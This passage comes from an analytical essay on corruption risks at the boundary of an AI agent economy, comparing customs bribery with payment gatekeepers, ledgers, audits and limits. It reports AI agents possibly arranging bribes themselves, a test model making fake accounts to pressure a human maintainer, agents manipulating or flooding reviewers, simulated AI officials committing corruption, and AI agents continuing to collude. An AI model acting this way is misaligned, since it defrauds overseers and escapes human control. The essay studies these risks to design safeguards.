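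Operators would also have secrets to sell. In their later paper, Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of the monitoring system and the conditions that trigger an intervention from agents, and keeping those conditions changeable, so that agents cannot stay just below a known threshold. Similar inside knowledge helped Amazon's suspended sellers and the ruling family's firms in Tunisia.

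Boundary operators might be better paid and more carefully vetted than most customs officials. The record at Rotterdam and on the American border suggests that good pay and a real risk of prison would prevent small bribes, but not all very large ones.

### Rules in code and a record of every crossing

Customs officials can take bribes for a decision only if the decision is theirs to make. Mastercard's software is supposed to enforce an agent's spending limit without anyone approving each payment. Cameroon's customs similarly removed an opportunity for bribery when it abolished the release note.

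*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) takes this idea much further by proposing that an agent's economic permissions depend on tests of how reliably it follows constraints, with a formal limit on possible losses. Certificates would lose force over time, and random repeat audits would catch agents that had changed since they passed. This would leave operators little discretion over individual agents.

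Tomašev and colleagues also want a tamper-proof ledger of everything agents do. A program could check every entry and find nearly every breach of a rule that nobody may convert more than $1,000 a day. But if owners may convert only earnings from genuine work, someone has to judge which work was genuine. Suppose auditors reopen every approval but can prove only one in three of the corrupt ones. With the $300,000 stake, that stops bribes for requests worth up to $150,000, but not for the $1 million request. The AT&T scheme ran for years despite detailed records.

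Code also moves some discretion to other people. The later paper proposes circuit breakers that pause trading when activity looks dangerous and allow full trading to resume once a person or system has classified the anomaly. Every hour of the pause would cost agents' owners money, so whoever classifies the anomaly could sell a quick restart, much as customs officials sell faster clearance. And if an AI "judge" decides whether an agent has completed a contract, as the same paper suggests, whoever configures the judge can decide the outcome of many contracts at once.

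Complete records could even help a corrupt operator. *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication* (Olimov, 2025) found that 429 firms in Tajikistan hid resources from officials to reduce the bribes they paid involuntarily. An operator who could read every agent's balance would know how much its owner could pay. To guard against predatory pricing, Tomašev and colleagues propose letting an agent use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget. The same method should make extortion harder, though it might also hide from auditors the unexplained wealth that would expose a corrupt deal.

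Code and records would therefore probably work best against bribes to break clear rules, which cover many small crossings. They would be much less effective against bribes to grant exceptions, change settings or sway judgements.

### Several gates, and owners who may profit from opening them

Both arguments assume a boundary with a gatekeeper, but current agent markets have several competing gatekeepers and some routes that require no approval. According to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026), the three companies are developing common standards for recognising trusted agents, but each will keep its own approval process. *Agent Identity Verification*, a page by the payments company Eco, describes a fourth approach, AP2, which relies on signed credentials in the user's own digital wallet. Under ERC-8004, agents don't need anyone's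 approval.

Klitgaard's equation starts with monopoly, and gatekeepers in an agent economy would have little of it. A payment company's employee who demanded money to approve an honest agent might lose the customer to a rival, just as officials in Benin charged less to motorcyclists, who had other routes. Coercive bribes should therefore be rarer than at a port, but collusive bribes need not be rarer, because competing gatekeepers can attract customers by being lenient, as two corrupt inspectors do when both can clear the same container.

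An AI agent economy that doesn't control entry has no gatekeepers to bribe. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* and found that most registrations were placeholders.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers that behaved like coordinated fake identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
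| Rated agents with no valid feedback once the researchers removed the suspected fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

According to *AgentValve*, a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a typical threshold for trust. A false rating is more like a forged customs invoice than a bribe, because there is no gatekeeper to bribe but deception is still possible.

The companies that run the boundary may also want to let more agents through. Mastercard's chief product officer expects a "superbloom" of AI business models with very high volumes of payments, and payment networks generally earn more when they carry more payments. An employee who approved agents readily might be doing what the employer wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a market failure of this kind, in which firms gain from speed while other people bear much of the risk from unverified work.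 According to PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026), the most valuable position in business payments belongs to those who decide what the software may do.

This could be capture without a bribe, because a company that owns both the gate and the fees has no official to pay off.

Lenient gatekeeping counts as capture only if the public relies on the gate for protection. A company that sets lenient rules for its own payment network is making an ordinary business decision. If a government relied on the same company to protect people's savings from a crash among AI agents, the company's interest in processing more payments would conflict with that task. Mastercard guarantees settlement to sellers, which probably gives it good reason to keep out agents that cannot pay, but much less reason to prevent losses to people outside its network.

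This objection describes today's markets better than either of the other two arguments, but it would be much weaker if someone built a sandbox with its own currency and an official exchange. Tomašev and colleagues say in their later paper that their framework needs some central infrastructure, which powerful people or a group of AI agents might capture. They conclude that its governors must remain "accountable and incorruptible". Customs history suggests that it would be safer to limit what the governors can sell.

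### When the payer is an AI agent

Importers and traffickers are people or companies run by people, but an AI agent might itself arrange a payment to a boundary operator, with or without its owner's instructions. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied an online marketplace where software can pay people to do tasks. Some accounts posted jobs in patterns that looked automated, but the researchers could not rule out that a human was behind them. The study shows that a payment channel exists, but it does not show that an agent has bribed anyone.

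An AI payer could change the deal condition. A fine deters an importer who has money to lose, but a penalty on an agent deters only if it takes something that matters to the agent's owner. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a verified legal owner and a deposit, similar to a transit bond, that it forfeits for malicious conduct. If the deposit were small and the owner were a shell company, the payer would have little to lose.

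Approaching operators would also be easier and less risky. A trafficker looking for a corrupt gatekeeper risks being reported by every honest one he approaches. An agent could send 100 messages in seconds, and a report would matter little to an owner nobody could identify.

The owner might not know about the bribe, just as an importer at Toamasina may never hear of a deal the broker makes. An agent told to convert its earnings as cheaply as possible could arrange the bribe itself, and investigators would have to decide whether the owner, the developer or nobody had intended it.

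Money may not be the only way to influence the people who run the boundary, or the cheapest. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model in one of its tests had made fake accounts to pressure the human maintainer of a software project. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate human reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. Someone who decides 300 requests in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. If requests grow tenfold with the same number of staff, that falls to less than ten seconds.

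Reviewers may also get worse at the job without any outside pressure. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of AI trading systems, warns that people tend to accept wrong advice from automated systems and are least practised when they suddenly have to take over. If a tired reviewer approves everything, someone seeking approval would have no reason to offer a bribe.

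### When the operator is an AI system

An AI system might also do the operator's job. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats AI overseers as direct counterparts of human regulators and market surveillance teams, with no stake in the rewards other agents pursue.

The deal condition is a poor guide to how a software operator would behave. Software has no salary to lose and cannot pay a fine, so *R* and *F* are both zero and the formula gives a minimum bribe of zero. But a program has no use for a bribe unless money serves a goal it acquired in training or from its instructions. Its honesty depends on how people built it and on whether someone can mislead it, and pay and dismissal don't directly affect either.

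There is some experimental evidence on AI officials, though not on bribes at a boundary. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) gave AI agents government roles, such as the treasury or parliament, in simulations of three different systems of government. Another AI model scored the transcripts for rule-breaking. The table shows the share of runs with at least one clear case of "core corruption", defined as direct abuse of authority or an exchange of value.

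| Model | "Communist" template | "Socialist" template | "Federal" template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed under every structure. The socialist template, which they associate with distributed authority and collective oversight, produced the lowest rates for the first two models. But the worst template was the communist one for one of those models and the federal one for the other, so a structure that restrains one model may not restrain another. Judging by the percentages, each combination seems to have been run only about ten times, and the labels describe invented settings rather than real countries.

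Replacing people with software would also make operators more alike. Some of Toamasina's inspectors had no suspicious partnerships, but if every AI reviewer were a copy of the same model, an argument that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

### Which customs remedies would carry over?

Random assignment should also work for the human reviewers of agents' requests, as long as the system keeps track of repeat requests. Suppose 2 of 20 reviewers are corrupt and the system draws one at random for each request. A dishonest owner has a 10 percent chance of getting a corrupt reviewer. But if the owner can withdraw a refused request and submit it again, ten attempts raise the chance to about 65 percent. An agent could resubmit a request in seconds, which is much easier than sending a container through a port ten times. The system would have to send repeat requests back to the first reviewer,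 or at least show their history to the next one.

Random assignment would do little among identical AI reviewers. Rotating staff might not help either, since *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that AI agents kept colluding after researchers removed the incentive and replaced their partner.

Having outsiders control the records looks like the remedy that would transfer best to an agent economy. A tamper-proof ledger would have the same weakness as the random draw at Toamasina, because it protects only the entries that someone makes. To find payouts with no matching approval, an auditor would need a second list from someone the operator does not control, such as the banks that pay out the converted money. This would be harder if one company issued the credentials, enforced the limits and settled the payments, because it would hold both lists.

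Tomašev and colleagues recommend several independent bodies with the power to investigate. If the company that runs the boundary chose and paid them, these bodies would have some of the same weaknesses as private inspection firms.

There is good evidence for reducing the gain from bribery, since bribery in Mozambique fell sharply on goods whose tariffs went to zero. The equivalent in an AI agent economy would be to let owners convert credits freely, which would end the bribery but also most of the separation from the human economy. Mozambique lost some revenue, whereas a sandbox would lose the protection it was built to provide.

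A limit on each approval is a compromise. If no operator can approve more than $20,000 at a time, and the stake is still $300,000, a detection rate of a little over 6 percent is enough to deter each bribe. Converting $1 million would take 50 approvals. If each carried an independent 7 percent chance of detection, the chance of escaping all 50 times would be less than 3 percent. But the person who can raise the limit would then be worth bribing, so at least two people from different organisations should have to agree to any change. Reputation scores cannot replace a limit because, as *AgentValve* points out, they do not cap how much a buyer relying on them can lose.

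Paying operators more looks much less promising. Their stake would have to grow as fast as the largest request does, and Ghana's police took bigger bribes after their pay doubled.

Displacement would probably happen among AI agents too, and might be faster. Importers in the Philippines had to change what they shipped or declared to avoid inspection, while an agent could switch to a more lenient payment network as soon as its owner had an account there. A shared list of refused agents would make this harder, but whoever maintained the list could take bribes to change it.
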